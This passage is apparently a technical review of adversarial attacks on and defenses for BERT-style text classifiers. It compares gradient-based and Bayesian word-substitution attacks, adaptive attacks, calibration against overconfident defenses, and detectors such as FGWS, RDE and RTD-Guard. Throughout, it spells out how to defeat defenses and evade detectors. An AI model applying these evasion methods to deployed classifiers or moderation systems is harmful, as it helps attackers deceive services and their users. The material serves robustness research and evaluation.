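On SST-2, FreeLB++ had no clear lead. With 30 steps, it scored 45.6% under TextFooler, compared with 42.7% for FreeLB and 46.7% for ADA. With only 872 development texts, the margin of error is at least three points. FreeLB beat FreeLB++ slightly under TextBugger and by almost four points under BAE. ADA's gain over undefended BERT was 13.9 points under TextFooler but only 3.5 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BAE. This pattern would be expected if TextFooler had produced ADA's extra training texts, and it shows how much ADA depends on the defender knowing the attack.

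### Newer defenses and copied baselines

FreeLB++ no longer ranks first when newer defenses are included. On IMDB with BERT, Li, Zhou and colleagues measured 60.0% accuracy under TextFooler for RSMI and 49.7% for EarlyRobust, which removes parts of BERT before adversarial training. FreeLB++ scored 44.2%. On AG News, RSMI and FreeLB++ scored about the same under TextFooler and TextBugger, but RSMI led by almost 11 points under BERT-Attack.

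Their own method, DiffuseDef, adds a layer to an already defended classifier and trains it to predict random noise added to the text's final vectors. At test time, DiffuseDef makes ten noisy copies of these vectors, removes noise from each in five steps and averages the results. Adding it to FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. The fresh noise in every query also makes it harder for the attacker to rank words, so the gain may overstate how many harmful variants DiffuseDef has eliminated.

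Zhu, Gu and colleagues also beat FreeLB++ with their own method, GAT. They attack each training text until the model's prediction changes, then undo the last substitution, which leaves a text that almost fools the model. Adversarial training then starts from both this text and the original. Even with one-step adversarial training, GAT scored 58.3% under TextFooler on IMDB, more than eight points above FreeLB++ with 50 steps. GAT's developers reported these results themselves, as FreeLB++'s developers did in 2021, so the results need the same independent checks.

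The BERT baselines in Bouri and Saoud's *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* appear to be copied from the 2021 benchmark rather than measured again, so they add no evidence about how the older defenses rank.

### Other tasks and newer encoders

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* tested PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT on four datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind. It ran its attacks on whole test sets, but it didn't follow the 2021 benchmark's limits or include FreeLB++.

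FreeLB beat PGD-K in every column of the 2021 benchmark. Under TextFooler, it beat PGD in only seven of these twelve combinations of dataset and model, while TA-VAT had the best score of the three defenses in eight. On MR, another set of short film reviews, all three made RoBERTa slightly less accurate under TextFooler than ordinary training did.

The gains also disappeared on SST-2 with BGE-M3, a more recent model with about five times as many parameters as BERT. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6% without a defense and 6.4% to 6.7% with the three defenses. The dataset affected accuracy far more than these defenses did. Undefended BERT kept 2.3% accuracy on paraphrase detection (MRPC) and 44.5% on SciTail, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

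TTSO++, the benchmark's own variant of a method that divides the model's raw scores by a large number during training, scored highest. With BERT on SST-2, it reached 43.3% under TextFooler, compared with 10.7% for TA-VAT. The method changes the scores that a greedy attack uses to choose words, so it especially needs testing against other kinds of attack.

The benchmark excluded generative language models such as Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 because they were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts in preliminary tests. Its creators argue that high accuracy under attack would mean little if a model does poorly before the attack. The benchmark's results therefore can't show whether the 2021 ranking would hold for a large language model trained to classify texts.

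## Did the gains survive stronger and adaptive attacks?

Most of the retested gains shrank sharply. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.0% to 26.2%. Under a stronger attack called TextGrad, accuracy was 6.0% without FreeLB and 7.3% with it. The 2021 benchmark could not have shown this, because its three attacks all use greedy search and none is tailored to the defense.

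### The lesson from image classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defenses from one machine learning conference. The defenses' developers claimed that they resisted white-box attackers but did not prove it. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each defense's developers had set.

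A defense can make gradients useless by including a step with no proper derivative, such as rounding. The attacker can then replace that step with a smooth function that has nearly the same output when computing gradients. If the defense alters its input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training with PGD did not rely on obfuscating gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR, a standard set of small images.

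After 2018, developers began to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, but these tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they examined, nearly all of which had passed such a test. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A benchmark with fixed attacks can therefore show that a defense is weak, but not that it is strong.

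### What an adaptive attacker would do

An adaptive attacker against ASCC and DNE would choose words outside the defender's synonym list. If a defender trained on "boring" and "dreary" as substitutes for "dull", the attacker would start with "tedious" or "flat". The benchmark's attackers used a different list from the defenders, but not one designed to avoid the defenders' words.

Smoothing defenses such as SAFER and RanMASK call for averaging over the randomness. If f_r is the classifier's output with random draw r, the attacker uses

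∇ E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇ f_(r_i)(x),

which is the average gradient over n random copies. Suppose the gradients on four copies predict that replacing "dull" with "dreary" will change the score for "negative" by −0.30, +0.10, −0.20 and 0.00. The second copy alone would tell the attacker to leave "dull" in place, but the average of −0.10 favors the change. DNE mixes synonyms at random when it classifies a text, so it needs the same treatment.

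An attacker without gradients can submit the same text several times and average the scores. If the scores for single copies have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 16 copies has a standard deviation of 0.05, and averaging six submissions reduces this to about 0.02. The benchmark's query limit allows about six submissions of each text, since TextFooler used 1,702 queries per IMDB review against SAFER and the limit for an average review is 10,400.

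If a defense counts votes, an attacker with the model's parameters can bypass the vote by computing gradients of the average scores behind it. Other attackers need a label-only search, which doesn't rank words by score and so isn't misled by unanimous votes as TextFooler is. Near the decision boundary, though, the predicted label varies randomly between queries. If each copy has a 55% chance of getting the wrong label, a vote among 100 copies is wrong about 82% of the time. The attacker then has to repeat queries, and the evaluator has to decide whether one wrong answer counts as a success.

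*TextDecepter* (2020) introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels, on the grounds that a service can easily hide its scores. *HQA-Attack* (2024) introduces another, which uses only labels and a synonym set, and states that no effective defense against it exists yet. That claim is too broad, because when a text has a certificate, the certificate holds however the attacker searches for substitutions, including by labels alone.

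### Scores that mislead the attacker

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily a text classifier can look robust without being so. A classifier turns its raw scores l_c into probabilities with the formula

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_k exp(l_k / T),

where the temperature T is normally 1. Changing T never changes which label has the highest probability. Suppose "negative" leads "positive" by 3 on the example review and by 1 after the attacker deletes "terrible". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.73, so the attacker knows that the word matters. At 0.05, the leads become 60 and 20, and both probabilities round to 1.0000. A greedy attacker can no longer rank the words.

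The remedy is calibration, which means choosing a new temperature that makes the probabilities realistic on ordinary labeled texts. The attacker runs the attack on the rescaled scores, then submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. This requires access to the raw scores but no suspicious queries, since the attacker fits the temperature on unaltered texts.

Raina and colleagues tested the idea with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of short film reviews. They also found that training can make a classifier overconfident by accident. The cause was a gradient normalization step in a defense originally developed for images, and they added the same step to other training methods:

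| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Same model, low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with normalization | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD with normalization | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC with normalization | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% |

The first two rows describe classifiers that give the same answer to every text, yet one appears three times as robust as the other. This difference is larger than any gain in the 2021 benchmark's main comparison, and calibration removes all of it.

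Without normalization, PGD scored 19.9%, FreeLB 19.5% and ASCC 15.1% under TextFooler, so their apparent gains were small to begin with. The results for ASCC with normalization and calibration match the plain ASCC results to the second decimal under all four attacks in the study, so both sets may come from the same run.

This doesn't show that FreeLB++ owes its lead in the benchmark to overconfidence, but the results don't rule it out. Calibration would be an easy way to check.

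Raina and colleagues also used the idea as a defense by dividing the raw scores by 200 during training, which pushes the model to separate the labels more widely. Even after calibration, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% for ordinary training and from 19.5% to 25.2% for FreeLB. Clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point or less. The result is encouraging for TTSO++, which also trains with divided scores, but calibration is only one of the attacks it would have to withstand.

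### A better search with the same synonyms

Even when the scores are informative, greedy search tests only a few of the possible combinations. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data via Bayesian Optimization*, search among all of them without testing each one. After each round of queries, they fit a statistical model that predicts how close an untested text will come to flipping the label. It treats two texts s and s′ as similar to the degree

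K(s, s′) = σ² × Π_i exp( −[w_i ≠ w_i′] / β_i ),

where the bracket is 1 if the texts differ at position i and 0 if they don't. A small β_i means that the word at position i matters a great deal. With β at 0.5, a difference there multiplies the similarity by 0.14, compared with 0.82 when β is 5. The attack estimates these values from its own queries, so its ranking of the words improves as it goes on, whereas TextFooler ranks them once at the start. It then submits the texts with the best predicted improvement. After a success, it looks for a version with fewer changed words.

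On AG News, Lee and colleagues compared TextFooler with the Bayesian search against an undefended BERT, using TextFooler's rules for substitutes in both attacks. TextFooler succeeded on 84.7% of texts with an average of 346 queries, and the Bayesian search succeeded on 96.0% with an average of 154. Accuracy was therefore about 14% under TextFooler and 4% under the Bayesian search, even though the classifier and the source of synonyms were the same. With WordNet synonyms, PWWS succeeded on 57.1% of texts, while the Bayesian search succeeded on 77.4% and again used fewer queries.

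An attack that averages 154 queries would have fit easily within the query limit for AG News, unlike the genetic attack and PSO, which Li and colleagues dropped from the 2021 benchmark.

### How TextGrad works

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, adapted PGD to real words. The attacker has the model's parameters and uses gradients to choose the positions and the substitutes together:

1. Collect the substitutes. A masked language model reads the original text once and proposes likely words for each position. Filters remove WordNet antonyms, very common words and fragments of words. Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs may change.
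2. Relax the choices. Each position i gets a number z_i between 0 and 1, the probability of changing the word there. Each substitute j at that position gets a probability u_ij, and these add up to 1. The z_i may add up to at most k, the number of changes allowed.
3. Sample back to text. The attack draws 20 actual texts from these probabilities.
4. Compute the loss and its gradients. The classifier scores the 20 texts, and the attack averages the gradients for z and u over them.
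5. Take a step. The attack moves z and u in the direction that lowers the loss, then projects them back into the permitted range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 20 times in total. The attack then draws 20 final texts and, from those that fool the classifier, keeps the one that a language model rates as most fluent. If none succeeds, it restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times.

If the attacker may change 25% of the eight-word example review, k is 2. Suppose a gradient step moves the values for "plot", "dull", "acting" and "terrible" to 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each and limits the results to the range 0 to 1, which gives 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 1, a total of 2. In the next round, "terrible" is changed in every sample, "dull" in 80% and "plot" in 20%. About one sample in six would have all three changed, exceeding the limit, so the attacker has to discard such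 texts at the end for the attack to be valid.

The loss has two parts. The attack term is

max( Z_y − max_(c ≠ y) Z_c, 0 ),

where Z_y is the raw score of the label that the classifier gave the original text. If "negative" scores 2.1 and "positive" 0.4, the term is 1.7. It reaches zero when the label flips, and from then on only the fluency term matters. That term is

Σ_i z_i Σ_j u_ij ( m(s_ij) − m(x_i) ),

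where m is a language model's loss on a word, s_ij is a substitute and x_i is the original. Replacing a predictable word with an improbable one raises it.

TextGrad samples texts made of real words, computes the loss on them, and uses the gradients only to adjust the sampling probabilities. Sampling helps the attack more than restarts do. On AG News, TextGrad fooled an undefended BERT on 74.5% of texts. This fell to 68.9% without restarts, and to 54.2% without restarts or sampling.

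### TextGrad against defended models

Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with several of the benchmark's defenses. They removed the norm bound from PGD and FreeLB, as the benchmark's creators had recommended, and allowed every attack in the table below to change up to 25% of a review. They also ran the Bayesian search with TextFooler's source of substitutes, and a greedy search with TextGrad's. For these two attacks they report success rates, which convert to accuracy under attack when multiplied out with clean accuracy:

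| Training | Clean | TextFooler | Bayesian, TextFooler's substitutes | Greedy, TextGrad's substitutes | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| PGD | 92.3% | 23.7% | 19.4% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 26.2% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 7.3% |
| InfoBERT | 92.9% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 17.1% | 7.0% |

FreeLB's advantage over ordinary training depends largely on the attacker using greedy search. With TextFooler's substitutes, the advantage is 10.2 points under greedy search but 2.2 under Bayesian search. With TextGrad's substitutes, it is 8.7 points under greedy search but 1.3 under TextGrad's own search. FreeLB evidently makes harmful combinations of substitutes harder for a greedy attacker to find, but most of them still exist.

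PGD's advantage held up better, falling from 7.7 points under TextFooler to 6.4 under Bayesian search and 4.1 under TextGrad. PGD ranked below FreeLB under TextFooler but above it under both stronger searches. The advantages of FreeLB, InfoBERT and ASCC under TextGrad are small enough to be due to chance.

Training on attacked texts worked better than any embedding-space method. A BERT trained on texts generated by TextFooler kept 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler and 16.0% under TextGrad, ten points more than ordinary BERT. Most of its gain was limited to TextFooler, but its gain under TextGrad was still larger than that of any embedding-space method.

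The defenses did no better on RTE, the small set of sentence pairs. TextGrad fooled ordinary BERT on 71.9% of the pairs it attacked, compared with 71.5% for PGD, 78.1% for FreeLB, 82.6% for InfoBERT and 67.5% for ASCC. With so few pairs, differences of several points may be due to chance, but these results don't suggest a large gain.

Hou and colleagues also measured how well adversarial texts made for one model fool another. TextFooler fooled an undefended RoBERTa on 69.4% of reviews when it attacked the model directly, but texts it had made to fool BERT fooled RoBERTa only 37.8% of the time. For TextGrad, the figures were 96.5% and 64.9%. The original tests of InfoBERT and Text-CRS relied on reused texts of this kind, so they were easier for the defense than even a fixed attack would have been.

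### A gradient attack that failed on one defense

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced an earlier white-box attack called GBDA. It keeps a table Θ with one number for every position in the text and every item in the model's vocabulary, and turns each row into weights:

π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T).

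Here g is random noise, and a low temperature T puts almost all the weight on one word. The classifier receives the weighted average of the word vectors, so the attacker can compute gradients for Θ. Penalties discourage texts that are unnatural or differ in meaning from the original. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one that fools the classifier.

GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. But it has no fixed limit on how many words it can change, so these results aren't comparable with the benchmark's.

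Guo and colleagues also used GBDA without access to the target model. They optimized Θ on GPT-2, then submitted samples to BERT and used only the labels it returned. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries per text, compared with 12.6% and 357 for TextFooler. Hiding the model's scores doesn't stop this attack, so it is a natural test for a voting defense.

When Hou and colleagues ran GBDA on the defended SST-2 models, it fooled ASCC on only 27.7% of reviews, leaving it with 63.6% accuracy, compared with about 13% for ordinary BERT. Based on this result alone, ASCC would appear to add about 50 points of robustness.

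The Bayesian search, which uses no gradients, reduced ASCC to 7.3%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, because an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one who can only query it. But TextGrad also uses gradients and broke ASCC easily, so the fault may lie in how GBDA and ASCC interact rather than in ASCC's gradients as a whole.

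### How much may the attacker change?

The limit on changed words can matter more than the defense. Hou and colleagues varied it for an undefended BERT on SST-2, whose reviews average about 20 words. The attacks fooled BERT on the following shares of reviews:

| Words that may change | In a 20-word review | TextFooler | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 2 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
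| 15% | 3 | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 75.4% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 5 | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 6 | 86.7% | 95.8% |

Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy would be about 80% with the 5% limit and 12% with the 30% limit.

TextGrad has its largest lead over TextFooler at the strictest limit. A greedy search with TextGrad's substitutes succeeded on only 18.0% of reviews at the 5% limit, so better substitutes aren't the main reason for the lead. When only one change is allowed, a greedy attacker changes the top-ranked word, even if a substitute for another word would have flipped the label.

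Hou and colleagues tested the defended models only against attackers that could change up to 25% of the words. FreeLB might keep more of its advantage when the attacker can change one or two words, since there are fewer combinations for a greedy search to miss.

### How far do these results reach?

SST-2 is hard to defend because changing five of a review's 20 words can remove every word that expresses an opinion. FreeLB++ also had no clear lead on SST-2 in the test by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, so TextGrad had less of a gain to overturn there than it might have had on AG News or IMDB.

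TextGrad uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still reverse the opinion. When people labeled a sample of the texts that had fooled a model, they gave only 43.5% of them the original label. The true accuracy of all these models is therefore probably well above 6% to 10%, although the comparison between them is less affected. The Bayesian search is a useful check because it took its substitutes from TextFooler's source instead and still removed most of FreeLB's advantage.

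The training settings also matter. Hou and colleagues trained FreeLB on SST-2 with two steps of size 0.1, and PGD with five steps of size 0.03. Removing the norm bound makes this FreeLB model similar to FreeLB++, but much of FreeLB++'s lead comes from training with 30 steps. It is still unclear whether the full 30-step version would withstand TextGrad on longer texts.

TextGrad has access to the model's parameters, but it isn't an adaptive attack because it treats every defense the same way. Against ASCC, for example, it doesn't look for words missing from ASCC's synonym list. An attacker who did might lower accuracy further.

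### Which defenses remain untested

Hou and colleagues tested six of the benchmark's eleven defenses: ADA, MixADA, PGD, FreeLB, InfoBERT and ASCC. Neither they nor Raina and colleagues tested SAFER, RanMASK, DNE, TA-VAT, or FreeLB++ with its full number of steps. Guo and colleagues attacked undefended models, as did Lee and colleagues.

A stronger attack can't lower the certified accuracy of SAFER and RanMASK as long as it stays within the assumptions of their proofs. Their benchmark scores are not certified, and an attacker who averaged over the defenses' randomness could lower them.

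DNE has no robustness certificate, so the evidence for its robustness must come from attacks. A convincing test would use both substitutes from outside its list and gradients averaged over its random mixtures.

Among newer defenses, DiffuseDef also needs testing against an attack that averages over its random noise before anyone accepts its large gains. GBM and S-GBT need testing against attacks that use gradients.

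## Can attacked texts be detected instead?

The defenses described so far try to make a classifier label attacked texts correctly. A detector leaves the classifier as it is and checks whether someone has tampered with the text. The service can then reject a suspicious text, try to repair it or pass it to a person. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that rejection makes sense when a company uses a classifier to learn what its customers think. The company learns nothing about its customers from an attacker's review, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

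Several detectors catch more than 90% of successful attacks in their developers' tests. Most of these tests use about as many attacked texts as unaltered ones, and the attackers don't know there is a detector.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector gives each text a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked texts it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unaltered texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random attacked text scores higher than a random unaltered one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

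None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, but the workload from false alarms does. If a share a of all texts has been attacked, then

false alarms per real alarm = FPR × (1 − a) / (TPR × a).

Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts and attackers have altered 1% of them. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 90 of the 100 attacked texts and 990 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, which is 11 false alarms for each attacked text it catches. Raising the TPR to 100% would only reduce this ratio to 9.9. Lowering the FPR to about 0.9% instead would reduce it to 1.

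Many papers also report the F1 score, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged texts that really were attacked:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

A detector that catches 96.6% of attacked texts (its TPR) and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered ones (its FPR) has an F1 score of 93.5% when there are equal numbers of each. If only 1% of texts have been attacked, its F1 score is 16%.

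### What gives an attacked text away?

In the earlier example, a greedy attack turned a negative review into "The plot was dreary and the acting horrific", which the classifier labeled positive with a probability of 0.54. Different detectors check for different traces of such an attack.

DISP, introduced in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), detects the altered words themselves and replaces them. One model marks words that look altered, and another estimates the embedding of each original word. DISP then substitutes a real word whose embedding is near that estimate and passes the repaired text to the classifier. Training requires attacked texts. Repair is also harder than detection, because "The plot was … and the acting …" could come from a good review or a bad one.

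The substitutes that fool a classifier are often rare words, because it has seen few training examples of them. FGWS, introduced in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), replaces each word below a frequency threshold with its most frequent synonym. It flags the text if this lowers the probability of the predicted label by more than a set amount. For example, if changing "dreary" to "dull" and "horrific" to "terrible" in a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.54 to 0.07, FGWS flags the review.

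WDR, from *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's raw scores change, much as a greedy attacker does to rank words. Deleting a substituted word tends to lower the wrong label's score. A second classifier, trained on attacked and unaltered texts, uses these changes to detect attacks. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested WDR on equal numbers of unaltered texts and texts altered by PWWS, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. WDR's accuracy was 92% to 94% on AG News but only 56% to 77% on the short reviews of Rotten Tomatoes, perhaps because an unaltered short review can also depend on a single word.

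*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) relies on the fact that an attacker's substitutions work together. Its method, RS&V, makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% to 80% of the words in each with random synonyms, leaving very common words alone. It adds up the copies' raw scores and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's original answer. RS&V can also repair the answer for a flagged text by returning the copies' label. The two labels already match for unflagged texts, so with repair on, RS&V always returns the copies' label. It is then in effect a smoothing classifier, like SAFER with averaged scores, that also flags suspected attacks.

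RDE, the method of Yoo and colleagues, looks inside the classifier. Just before BERT chooses a label, it represents the text as 768 numbers, or features. RDE learns how these features are distributed for the training texts with each label, then flags a new text whose features would be unusual for its predicted label k. Apart from a constant for each label, the log density is −d²/2, where

d² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

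Here z holds the text's features, μ_k is their average for label k, and Σ_k describes how the features vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, a shift of one unit from the average gives a d² of 1 in the first and 25 in the second.

Some combinations of BERT's features hardly vary, so a tiny error in estimating the average can produce a huge d². RDE therefore compresses the features to 100 numbers. It then estimates the average and spread from the most tightly grouped half or so of the training texts, so that outliers can't distort them. On Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler, these two steps raised the TPR for BERT from 41.3% to 97.9%. RDE needs access to the classifier's features but not to attacked texts.

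### Which detector did best?

Yoo and colleagues released a benchmark of attacked texts from IMDB, AG News, Yelp and SST-2. The attacks are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler with strict limits that Morris and colleagues matched to human judgment. The benchmark includes attacks on a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, but the published comparison of detectors covers only BERT and RoBERTa.

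Evaluators can assemble the test data in two ways. In Scenario 1, the evaluator attacks one part of the test set and takes unaltered texts from another, in roughly equal numbers. In Scenario 2, the attacked and unaltered texts come from the same part, so many texts appear in both forms and the proportions depend on how often the attack succeeds. The evaluator discards failed attacks in both scenarios.

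With BERT in Scenario 1, FGWS and RDE had the following true positive rates at an FPR of 10%:

| Dataset | TextFooler, FGWS | TextFooler, RDE | PWWS, FGWS | PWWS, RDE | BAE, FGWS | BAE, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.6% | 96.6% | 88.2% | 87.8% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| AG News | 82.4% | 95.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 64.3% | 96.6% |
| Yelp | 84.6% | 97.9% | 88.9% | 92.7% | 62.4% | 97.1% |
| SST-2 | 60.8% | 66.1% | 79.9% | 54.3% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

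RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. (TF-adjusted produced too few successful attacks on SST-2 to test.) FGWS had a higher TPR than RDE in five combinations, all with PWWS. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists many rare words and is also one of FGWS's sources of replacements. BAE chooses substitutes that are likely under a language model, so FGWS finds fewer rare words to replace. These results may even overstate how well FGWS works, because the evaluators tuned its frequency threshold on texts altered by each attack.

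Detectors with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of attacked texts at a given FPR. On SST-2 with PWWS, FGWS and RDE had AUCs of 86.7% and 86.6%, but at an FPR of 10%, FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacked texts and RDE caught 54.3%. A service that can tolerate only a few false alarms should compare detectors at a low FPR.

Scenario 2 shows the effect of fewer successful attacks. TF-adjusted fooled BERT on only about 11% of IMDB reviews, which left roughly one attacked text for every nine unaltered ones. RDE's TPR stayed at 98.8%, but its F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%.

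Failed attacks make detection harder still. On AG News, BAE succeeded on 14% of texts and TF-adjusted on 5%, so in practice most of the texts they alter would still get the right label. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, RDE's AUC dropped sharply for these two methods. Missing a failed attack does no harm if only the label matters, but a company that wants to remove every fake review would still need to catch it.

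### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors mostly combine the older signals. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses gradients to find a text's 20 most important words, masks them one at a time and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves. A small network then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text as attacked or unaltered. Masking moved the vectors of attacked texts about twice as far as those of unaltered ones. Masking random words gave almost the same ratio, so the attack seems to make the whole representation less stable, including the parts that come from unaltered words.

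The detector GPS averaged about 88% accuracy over 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. Tuck and Verma claim more than 85% accuracy, but GPS fell short of that in five of six cases against BERT-Attack, with a low of 75.5% for the classifier DeBERTa on IMDB. Its performance also depends on which attacks it is trained on. When trained on DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, GPS had an F1 score of 94.3% on texts from the same attack but 64.9% on texts from BERT-Attack.

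*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects attacked texts without using gradients or training on attacked texts. It uses ELECTRA, a language model already trained to spot words that another model has replaced. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious words and flags the text if the probability of the predicted label changes by more than about 0.3. In one AG News item, an attack had replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the predicted label from science and technology to world news. When RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, the classifier returned to the original label.

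RTD-Guard needs only two queries per text, whereas WDR needs at least one per word. RTD-Guard also scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack from the 2022 benchmark. Under PWWS on AG News, its TPR was 98.1%, compared with 94.2% for WDR, 91.0% for FGWS and 89.7% for RDE. However, Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2, where the older detectors did worst. They also report the TPR only at an FPR of 10%. At that setting, if 1% of texts were attacked, RTD-Guard would raise about ten false alarms for each attack it detected.

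### When the attacker knows the detector

Testing on a fixed set of attacked texts can't measure how well a detector works against an adaptive attacker, who has to fool both the classifier and the detector. In image classification, detectors have a poor record against such attackers. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

FGWS has an obvious weakness. It never changes a word above its frequency threshold, so an attacker who uses only common words will never trigger it. Wang and colleagues let attackers query the classifier and the detector together, using a CNN on AG News. They counted a text as correct if the final label was right after any repair:

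| Attack | No detector | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker aware | RS&V, attacker unaware | RS&V, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Hard-label attack | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

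The paper gives two different figures for TextFooler without a detector, and one is probably a typo. Whichever figure is correct, FGWS lost most of its benefit once the attackers could query it.

RS&V lost almost nothing in this test, but that doesn't settle whether it is robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that its random answers make it harder for an attacker to find good substitutions. An attacker could reduce that randomness by submitting each text several times and averaging the answers, but Wang and colleagues don't describe testing this. RS&V also draws its synonyms from WordNet and the counter-fitted embeddings, the same sources that PWWS and TextFooler use. SAFER lost about 15 points in the 2021 benchmark when its defender no longer had the attacker's synonym list, and RS&V might also lose some of its protection against an attacker who uses different synonyms.

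RDE depends on attackers stopping as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text near the boundary between two labels, where few ordinary texts lie. An attacker can instead keep substituting words until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. Yoo and colleagues tested this on IMDB with an attacker who stopped only when that confidence exceeded 90%. With RoBERTa, RDE's AUC fell from 98.6% to 92.9% under TextFooler and from 97.2% to 92.0% under PWWS. With TextFooler, reaching the higher confidence took only about a quarter more queries.

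FGWS improved slightly in the same test, probably because more substitutions introduce more rare words. Its AUC with RoBERTa and PWWS was 95.3%, now higher than RDE's. A defender could run both detectors, and an attacker would then need common words that also produce high confidence. No one appears to have tested that combination.

When the attacker went further and made the classifier almost certain of the wrong label, the texts did evade RDE. Yoo and colleagues reply that these texts had more grammatical errors and changed the original meaning more, so a person or another detector could notice them. This is reasonable, but in saying so they concede that RDE alone doesn't stop such an attacker.

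A patient attacker should also be able to evade WDR, because deleting words one at a time reveals little if the wrong label no longer depends on any single word. None of the studies discussed here tests this. DISP also lacks an adaptive test. Wang and colleagues left DISP out because its extra models made the attacks too slow. GPS might fail against an attacker who favors substitutes that keep the text's vector stable under masking, but Tuck and Verma used standard attacks in their main experiments.

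Anyone can download the ELECTRA model behind RTD-Guard, so an attacker could discard every substitute that the model marks as a likely replacement. RTD-Guard caught 98% or more of the texts produced by BAE, which suggests that choosing words that fit the context isn't enough by itself to evade it. But RTD-Guard masks only five words (or pieces of words), and an attacker may change about 21 words in an average IMDB review under the 2021 benchmark's limits. If masking those five changes the wrong label's probability by less than about 0.3, RTD-Guard won't flag the review. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who targets only the classifier, and they report no test against one who also tries to evade RTD-Guard.

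### Provoking false alarms

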